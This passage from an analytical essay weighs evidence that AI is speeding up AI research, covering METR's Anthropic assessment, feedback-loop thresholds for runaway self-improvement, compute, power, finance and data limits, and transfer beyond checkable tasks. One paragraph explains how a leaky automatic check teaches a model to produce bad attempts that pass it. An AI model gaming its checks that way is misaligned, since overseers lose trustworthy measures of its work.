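| 1.3 | 1.45–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.05–2.4 | 4.2–5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6–9 |
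| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

METR would not be surprised by a value between 1.3 and 3, and that range becomes about 2 to 25. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the second row applies, and the uplift before the third step is closer to 5 than to 10.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calls this "serial labor acceleration". Having ten times as many researchers would usually achieve less, because they would have to divide the work and keep one another informed. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration as the point at which a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have staff who do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

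### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli disputes both the cause of the speed-up and the size of the uplift.

On the cause, he objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. In Cotra's formula, the pace of algorithmic progress depends only on the product of labour and experimental compute, which must rise ninefold for the pace to triple. That could happen if researchers worked nine times as fast with compute on its old trend, or three times as fast with three times the compute. Tadepalli thinks the second is far more likely, since a company whose researchers suddenly got more done would want to give them more chips for their experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to the old trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

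Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half once this is taken into account. Greenblatt's equation makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If compute has grown in proportion to labour, labour accounts for 55% of the logarithm of the combined gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits his conclusion.

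This is an argument about what Anthropic had reason to do, and nobody outside the company has the figures for what it did. If Anthropic divided its compute roughly as OpenAI did, cutting back on final training runs would not have freed much for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used 10% of its research compute on final runs in 2024 and 90% on experiments, so moving all the compute from final runs to experiments would have increased experimental compute by only a ninth. A large increase would have had to come from new chips or from chips that were serving customers.

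Tadepalli also objects that the reported uplift is too large to believe. The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which employees chose an emoji to show how much the best internal model sped up their work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. People may remember a few unusually productive days, like the one when Tadepalli finished in eight hours a review that would normally have taken him a full working week. They may also answer "12 times" more readily than "1,100% more".

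He tests the idea by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. Under his assumptions, a company with a sevenfold uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than lose its AI. He suspects Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. He reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2.

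Greenblatt's equation turns the first answer into an uplift. Losing 30% of compute multiplies progress by 0.7^0.45, or 0.85. An uplift that exactly makes up for the loss must satisfy

uplift^0.55 = 1 / 0.85,

which gives about 1.3. The answer about headcount leads to nearly the same number. According to Tadepalli, an uplift of this size would make overall progress only 10–12% faster. He expects the true effect to be larger, though not by much.

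The OpenAI comparison is weaker than it looks, because its baseline, GPT-5.2, is already a capable model from December 2025. The 1.3 figure measures only what newer models add to the help GPT-5.2 already gave. The figure also comes from a different company than Anthropic. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind's results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic, so Anthropic may be unusual.

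Other measures of uplift disagree almost as widely.

| Evidence | Group | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, value of work | Technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4–2 |
| Survey, speed of work | The same | 3 |
| Staff survey for Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, April 2026 | About 4 |
| Code merged per day, against earlier years | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Slack polls | Anthropic, October 2026 | About 12 |
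| Trade-offs against compute and headcount | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | About 1.3, over GPT-5.2 |

The first two rows come from a survey by METR (2026). METR expected people's estimates of speed to overstate the change in value. For example, a worker may now finish in an hour a task that was not worth doing when it took three. The Slack polls asked about speed, so their results probably overstate the change in value too.

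Counting lines of code avoids relying on self-reports, but programmers can write more lines without producing more research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated what eight times as much code would imply if each line were as good and concise as before. Every model he tried gave a researcher uplift above 2 from coding agents alone, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

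Even carefully designed surveys of a company's own staff are hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the broad answer options, and pointed to its own earlier finding that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

An uplift of about 3, combined with roughly three times the expected experimental compute, would fit METR's doubled pace, Kwa's lower bound and the tendency of staff to overestimate. Cotra's figure of 10 would fit the same pace if compute had stayed on trend. Under the first account, progress can keep accelerating only as fast as Anthropic can add chips, whereas under the second, AI is causing nearly all of the acceleration.

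### The condition for running away

*Self-sustaining acceleration* means AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for it. The paper came out in September, before METR's assessment, and two of its nine authors work at METR.

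They state the condition using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat output with respect to fertiliser is 0.3.

The quantity that might run away is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training compute. Higher efficiency affects the rate of new improvements in two ways. Earlier discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements. The total effect is

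*E* = *d* + *c* × *k*,

where *d* is the direct elasticity of new improvements to algorithmic efficiency, *k* is the elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency, and *c* is the elasticity of new improvements to AI capability. The product *c* × *k* is the feedback loop that Good had in mind.

The critical value of *E* is 1. Once efficiency has doubled, developers have to find twice as much improvement each month to keep the same percentage growth. If *E* is below 1, they fall short and growth slows. If *E* is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and if it is above 1, growth speeds up without outside help.

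As an invented example, suppose that *d* is 0.2, *k* is 0.5, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| *c* | *E* | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | Falls by 19% | 47 months | 182 months |
| 1.6 | 1.0 | None | 30 months | 60 months |
| 2.2 | 1.3 | Rises by 23% | 21 months | 28 months |

The three cases look identical after the first six months, but by the tenth doubling the slowest has taken more than six times as long as the fastest. In the bottom row, all later doublings, however many, would fit into the four months after the tenth. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. No real process can reach infinite capability, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point.

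Under the formula, machines that can design better machines might still not cause the explosion Good described. Even with AI doing all AI research, *E* could be 0.7 if improvements got harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. *E* could also exceed 1 while people still did part of the work.

Even an *E* above 1 may not last, because AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computation, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total computation needed falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even unlimited progress on that process could only double overall efficiency. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that controls the chips already gets 50% of the performance they could deliver, better code can at most double their performance. Cunningham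 and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

### Is the loop strong enough?

To estimate where AI research stands, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors that someone could measure. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

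For the first factor, they use estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. For the third, they use the ECI and find that multiplying efficiency by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points. The second factor must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

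At the threshold, each gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to another of the same size. Tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points. At the threshold, those seven points would triple research effort without more staff or chips, which would triple efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

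The actual figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). This gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, where 1 would sustain acceleration.

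Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and labour is only one input to research, so the true average was probably below 9%. But the average covers a period that began with almost no uplift, and they think each point is worth more now than before. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If research effort still triples every year, their formula gives very different answers depending on which of their several figures for the growth of algorithmic efficiency is used.

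| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The last figure comes from a 2026 estimate covering every stage of training, and with it 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now growing fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the return to research falls to 0.68 and the threshold rises to 23%.

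METR's findings suggest that the 9% is out of date, but METR published no figure for research productivity per ECI point that could replace it. The acceleration METR measured also took place while Anthropic was adding staff and chips, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue after those stopped growing.

A loop well below the threshold can still have a large effect. Suppose someone finds a 10% improvement in algorithms and the loop's strength is 0.6. The better AI that results brings a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, until the process stops at a total of about 25%, two and a half times the original gain. So the pace can double even if the loop is too weak to run away.

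The staff reports suggest that the figure may have risen. If uplift tripled from 4 in April to 12 in October, the method that gave 9% would give a figure above the 15% threshold, provided Anthropic's models gained fewer than about seven ECI points over the same months. But the two uplift figures come from different surveys, and METR considers the second very loose evidence. It is reasonable to think the loop is closer to the threshold than it seemed in September, but not to conclude that it has crossed it.

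### Can thinking replace experiments?

Many economists expect limited computing power for experiments to restrict how much AI research can speed itself up. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but there are no more chips to test them on, research may hardly speed up. The size of this effect depends on whether thinking and computing power are substitutes, so that better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, or complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

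In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether labour can substitute for compute in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how far the companies shifted between researchers and compute when their relative price changed. Their baseline estimate was that the two are substitutes. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the best current models, and so need more compute as models grow, they estimated that the two are complements. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

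The table shows why the answer matters so much. It assumes that labour and compute start with equal weight and that compute stays fixed. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (labour cannot replace compute at all) | 1 | 1 |
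| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 266 |

The last three rows are within a factor of about two and a half of one another with ten times the labour, but differ more than a hundredfold with a thousand times. Evidence from the first stage of automation can therefore rule out the top row fairly easily, but it is much less useful for predicting what would happen once AI did nearly all the work.

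*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the most pessimistic views, but Anthropic redacted the details of the analysis, and the finding covers only a year.

### Davidson's three links

METR's report persuaded Davidson that AI is better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He is less sure that progress will then run away, and he explains why by dividing the feedback loop into three links.

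The first link is that more capable AI supplies more research labour. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in the ECI seems to have brought a large rise in research labour.

In the second, more labour produces more total research effort. He changed his mind less about this. If compute were a strict bottleneck, extra labour would have made hardly any difference, and he takes the doubled pace as proof that it did make a difference. But he always thought it more plausible that compute would become a bottleneck later, and METR's evidence doesn't rule that out.

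He also mentions improvements that work only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. If automated researchers made algorithms a hundred times better while training compute tripled, developers would get only a threefold benefit until they had more chips.

The third link runs from research effort back to more capable AI. He thinks this link is a little stronger than he had believed, because some recent progress came from unusually easy improvements, such as those in reinforcement learning.

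Davidson argues that sceptics can't reject all three changes. Someone who doubts that AI supplied much of the labour still has to explain the faster progress, and should conclude that research effort pays off better than expected. This holds only if the other inputs stayed on trend, and Davidson assumes that growth in compute has not accelerated. Tadepalli's explanation is extra experimental compute, which would raise research effort from outside the feedback loop. If that explanation is right, progress could double without any of the three links being stronger than Davidson used to think.

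Davidson adds that AI progress would become two to three times as fast if AI took over AI research, even without any further acceleration. He does not think people could cope with that. If each 10% gain in intelligence takes one month, as assumed earlier, a threefold speed-up alone would cut four years to sixteen months.

### Is it five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology forecaster, argued in a September 2026 essay that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to run away. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, its strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with their estimate of about 0.6. At that strength, a 10% improvement in algorithms would grow to no more than 12.5% before the effect died out.

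Modest estimates of uplift lead to a similar conclusion. METR's survey of technical workers found that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. If we use that range instead of the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, each of the 16 ECI points adds only 2–4%, and the loop is 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Accounting for labour being only part of research would weaken it further.

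The best reply is METR's assessment, which appeared two months after the essay. If AI is responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, its effect on research there is much larger than those modest estimates. The survey also covered technical workers in general, while the loop depends on the people who train the most advanced models and on the internal models that only they can use. And a ratio of five or ten describes the loop at only one moment. The loop was far more than ten times too weak when AI could barely write a working program and contributed almost nothing to AI research.

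Naam's estimate could still hold despite METR's findings if Tadepalli is right about experimental compute. Deciding between them would require knowing how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These are the figures Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to publish. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them.

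## Can chips, electricity, money and data keep up?

AI companies can probably get enough chips, electricity, money and data to maintain their recent pace through 2027. Maintaining it until 2030 would be much harder, because by then they would be spending several per cent of the world's economic output. A forecast for 2032 therefore depends far more on these inputs than a forecast for 2027 does.

### Chips and data centres

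The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Developers use more chips at once, train for longer and buy better chips. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, though it is not statistically significant.

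A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only if the company takes a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest was used to run other companies' models or to select the posts and advertisements people saw.

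That leaves room for a few more years of fast growth. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and quadruple what they have each year, while the world total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, passing 40% by mid-2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. They would reach that limit sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expanded at the same rate. The AI 2027 scenario required less than this. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumed that the leading American company would have 15–20% of world compute in 2026 and 2027.

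Longer training runs will also stop adding to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that length around 2027. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4) instead of fivefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

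The chips also need buildings. Epoch AI found from its database of data centres that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the trend continued, the record would reach six million H100s by January 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million, which implies a doubling only every eleven months. A site that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so any larger site due by then would probably be under construction already. Companies could still get round the limit by training one model across several sites.

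Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that compute would grow more slowly because larger data centres take longer to build. xAI finished the first Colossus, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but very large data centres usually take one to three years. The essay's date for Hyperion, late 2029 or 2030, now looks too late, though it may have been for the finished site.

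Construction takes so long that most of the compute available in 2027 is already running or under construction, though late deliveries can still reduce the total. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other firms were late in supplying capacity. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

### Electricity

Data centres used almost 20% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The largest AI sites are growing much faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing power at the largest site doubles every seven months, which implies that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

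The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that AI data centres will use about three times as much electricity by 2030. If efficiency keeps improving 1.4-fold a year for five years, that electricity would support about 16 times as much computing (3 × 1.4⁵), or growth of 1.7-fold a year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so the IEA's central outlook implies that growth in computing will slow sharply. The agency also says that bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

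The IEA lists delays for transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging. Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on site, often with gas turbines, but the IEA lists delays for turbines too. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting in connection queues worldwide. This total includes renewable power and storage as well as data centres, so it is a poor measure of how much AI capacity is waiting. The IEA thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect.

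Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, project that the largest training runs of 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The biggest sites in late 2026 were close to one gigawatt. If their power doubled every ten months, they would reach 4 gigawatts in August 2028 and 16 in April 2030. Sixteen gigawatts is more than three times the 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI took as the capacity of all American AI data centres when it made the projection. Power is therefore a serious obstacle to continuing the trend until 2030, but for 2027 it mainly determines whether particular sites open on time.

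### Money

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft's capital spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion implied by their January plans. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless someone slows AI development.

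These companies used to pay for data centres mostly with cash from their other businesses. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, and their cash from operations 23%. On those trends, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. All five companies remain profitable, partly because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over many years.

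They are borrowing to cover the difference. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank expects AI businesses to need still more financing in 2027. It does not predict when lenders might refuse, and nobody can work that out from construction schedules.

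Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's data centres and chips, a project the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. The largest part is $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money in stages, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backs $30 billion of this debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5% because it has no such backing and is repaid last.

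This is good evidence that lenders were willing to finance AI on a huge scale in 2026. But it also illustrates the Bank of England's concern. Broadcom earns more when Anthropic takes more chips, and would have to cover much of the debt if Anthropic could not pay. A fall in Anthropic's revenue could therefore hurt its supplier and its lenders at the same time.

Even willing lenders can't support the present growth for long. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth of that spending at fourfold a year. World output is a little over $100 trillion, so 1% of it is about $1 trillion, 25 times what Anthropic spends. At fourfold growth, the time needed to reach that level is

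log 25 / log 4 = 2.3 years.

Anthropic alone would be spending 1% of world output around the end of 2028. A single training run costs much less than all of a company's compute, and Epoch AI estimates training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Companies rarely publish what a run costs, so the first two rows of this table use assumed figures.

| Cost in 2026 | Yearly growth | Time to reach 0.1% of world output | Time to reach 1% |
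|---|---|---|---|
| One training run, if it costs $1 billion | 3.5-fold | 3.7 years | 5.5 years |
| One training run, if it costs $4 billion | 3.5-fold | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| All of Anthropic's compute, $40 billion | 4-fold | 0.7 years | 2.3 years |

Quadrupling the assumed starting cost brings the date forward by only about a year. The 1% ceiling is not fixed. Epoch AI calculates that total AI capital spending was already approaching 1% of world output in 2026. Spending could go far beyond that only if AI made the economy grow much faster, so anyone who extends the compute trend into the 2030s is assuming that AI will already have had a large economic effect.

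Financial analysts expect spending to level off. Their average forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. A dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so with flat spending, new computing capacity would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. These forecasts could easily be too low, because the companies raised their own plans for 2026 by $80–100 billion between January and October.

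### Data

Developers need new training text much faster than people write it. Epoch AI estimates, according to the Longterm Wiki, that the stock of high-quality text is about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. By a common rule of thumb, the amount of text should grow with the square root of training compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text each year. At that rate, a developer who trained on 30 trillion tokens in 2026 would need all 300 trillion in 2029.

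Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text that an AI system has generated, such as rewritten articles or worked answers to invented questions. A new model may learn the old one's mistakes, so developers have to filter out the bad text. In programming and mathematics, software can do this. A developer can let a model attempt a problem a thousand times, run each answer through an automatic test, and train the model on the attempts that pass. The supply of this data depends on how many chips a company can spare and how many suitable problems it can produce, and very little on how much people write.

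A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop progress in programming or AI research by 2027. It could matter more for work that a program can't grade, such as negotiating a treaty. Companies publish little about how much synthetic data they use or how well it works, so it is harder to predict when data will limit progress than when chips, electricity or money will.

### The 2024 projection, two years on

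Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four possible limits: power, chip production, data, and a "latency wall", a minimum training time set by unavoidable delays in the calculations. It concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model using 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that power and chip production looked like the biggest obstacles.

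Growth has so far been at least as fast as the study assumed. Epoch AI now puts it at fivefold a year. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 2030 figure is 400 times larger. Fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach it in late 2029, and fivefold growth in spring 2029. But fivefold growth should have produced a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026, and no company has disclosed one. Developers now reveal so little that outsiders can't tell whether growth has slowed or a company has kept such a run secret.

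The study correctly predicted trouble with power and chips, but its four limits did not include money, which was worrying a central bank by late 2026. In April 2025, Epoch AI still thought that companies would probably get the capital they needed and that power was more likely to be the problem, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, still found continued growth feasible, but named a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons the trend might break.

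### Would a limit in 2030 affect a forecast for 2027?

| Input | Recent growth | What a forecast for 2027 needs | Nearest known limit | When it could bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | Chips already on order | The leading companies' share of world supply | 2028–2030 |
| Electricity | Power at the largest site doubles every ten months | Sites now under construction | Grid connections, turbines and transformers | Already delaying some projects |
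| Money | Capital spending rises 70% a year | Another year of heavy borrowing | Lenders' confidence | At any time, and around 2029 on present trends |
| Human text | Need grows about 2.2-fold a year | Little more than developers already have | About 300 trillion tokens | 2026–2032 |

People who expect superintelligence soon can accept every row of this table. They expect AI to speed up research mainly by finding better algorithms, which need no new power stations, so a shortage in 2030 would come too late to matter. A financial crisis could come sooner, but it would not remove the chips that companies already have. By Epoch AI's estimate, chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the total would reach about 53 million by the end of the year. Here is what different levels of spending would add in 2027, ignoring delivery delays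 and worn-out chips.

| Spending on chips in 2027 | H100-equivalents added | Total at the end of 2027 | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 83 million | 137 million | 2.6-fold |
| Same as in 2026 | 50 million | 103 million | 1.9-fold |
| Half as much as in 2026 | 25 million | 78 million | 1.5-fold |

Even if spending halved, the world's stock of chips would still grow by about half by the end of the year. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" if growth in compute slows, because companies can keep doing research and training new models with the compute they have.

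But Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year when METR measured the speed-up, so nobody has yet seen AI research accelerate on a fixed amount of compute. Research also has to compete with paying customers for chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. If research can't speed up much on a fixed amount of compute, a company that lost its financing in 2027 would fall behind the forecast within months.

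The reply is therefore strong for forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but weaker for any date that depends on several more years of growth. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by about 2030, compute will probably grow more slowly from then on. People who expect progress to come mainly from more compute should then expect the chance of superintelligence arriving in any one year to fall, unless someone finds a better method.

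## Does success on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

Extra computing power helps most where developers can tell good work from bad. Computers can often check work in programming and mathematics automatically, and AI has advanced fastest in those fields. Superintelligence would also have to outdo people at work that takes experts months or years to judge. A company could therefore have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still be far from superintelligence.

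### Why checkable tasks come first

Reinforcement learning works only if the developer has a way to recognise success. The developer can run a set of tests on a program, or have a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

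Even a slightly unreliable check causes problems when good attempts are rare. Suppose a model gets 1% of its attempts at a hard task right. If the developer runs a perfect check on 1,000 attempts, only the 10 good ones pass. If the check also lets through 5% of the bad attempts, about 60 pass, and only 10 of those are good. Training on those 60 mostly teaches the model to produce bad attempts that pass the check. A human expert grading business plans probably makes more mistakes than that, and works much more slowly.

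Researchers who measure AI also favour tasks that a machine can mark, because they want to score thousands of attempts cheaply. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy ones, even within computer science. The tasks that benchmarks favour are also the easiest for developers to train on. Benchmark scores may therefore overstate how good AI is at work in general, and the error can grow as developers put more effort into tasks they can check.

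METR's time horizons, which rate tasks by how long skilled people need for them, have this weakness. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", so AI is improving at this kind of work too. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

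### Evidence of broad ability

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most impressive single result. Williams also mentions a solution to another of the Millennium Prize problems, and thousands of previously unknown security holes that AI found in widely used software during 2026. A computer can check achievements of this kind, by running a proof through Lean or trying an attack on a program. They are therefore better evidence of AI's progress on checkable work than of its performance elsewhere. They are still some evidence of judgement, because Lean can confirm a finished proof but can't identify which half-finished approach deserves another week. Claude and the mathematician guiding it had to make many such choices well before they had a complete proof to check.

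ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar tasks. It places the system in small game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People could solve every environment, while the leading models at the time scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. These scores count against the view that models can only repeat what they have practised. But software can check whether a player has won such a game, so developers can generate similar games and train models on them.

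The Remote Labor Index is better evidence that ability carries over, because the work is varied and the standard is what a human professional produced. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, the best score had risen to 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. It reported about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

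A freelance project is easier than most jobs in that the client has already written down what they want. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This is compatible with matching a professional on two freelance projects in five, since an employer would not accept that rate from a person either.

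### What agents do inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, estimates how often the company's agents succeed, without human intervention, on tasks that its researchers actually delegate. It groups the tasks by how long a person would need. On tasks of two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded 35% of the time, up from 13%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over that period, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

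The averages combine very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Engineers can test that code automatically, at least in part, yet the agents did much worse at writing it, so a simple division into checkable and uncheckable work doesn't explain the gap.

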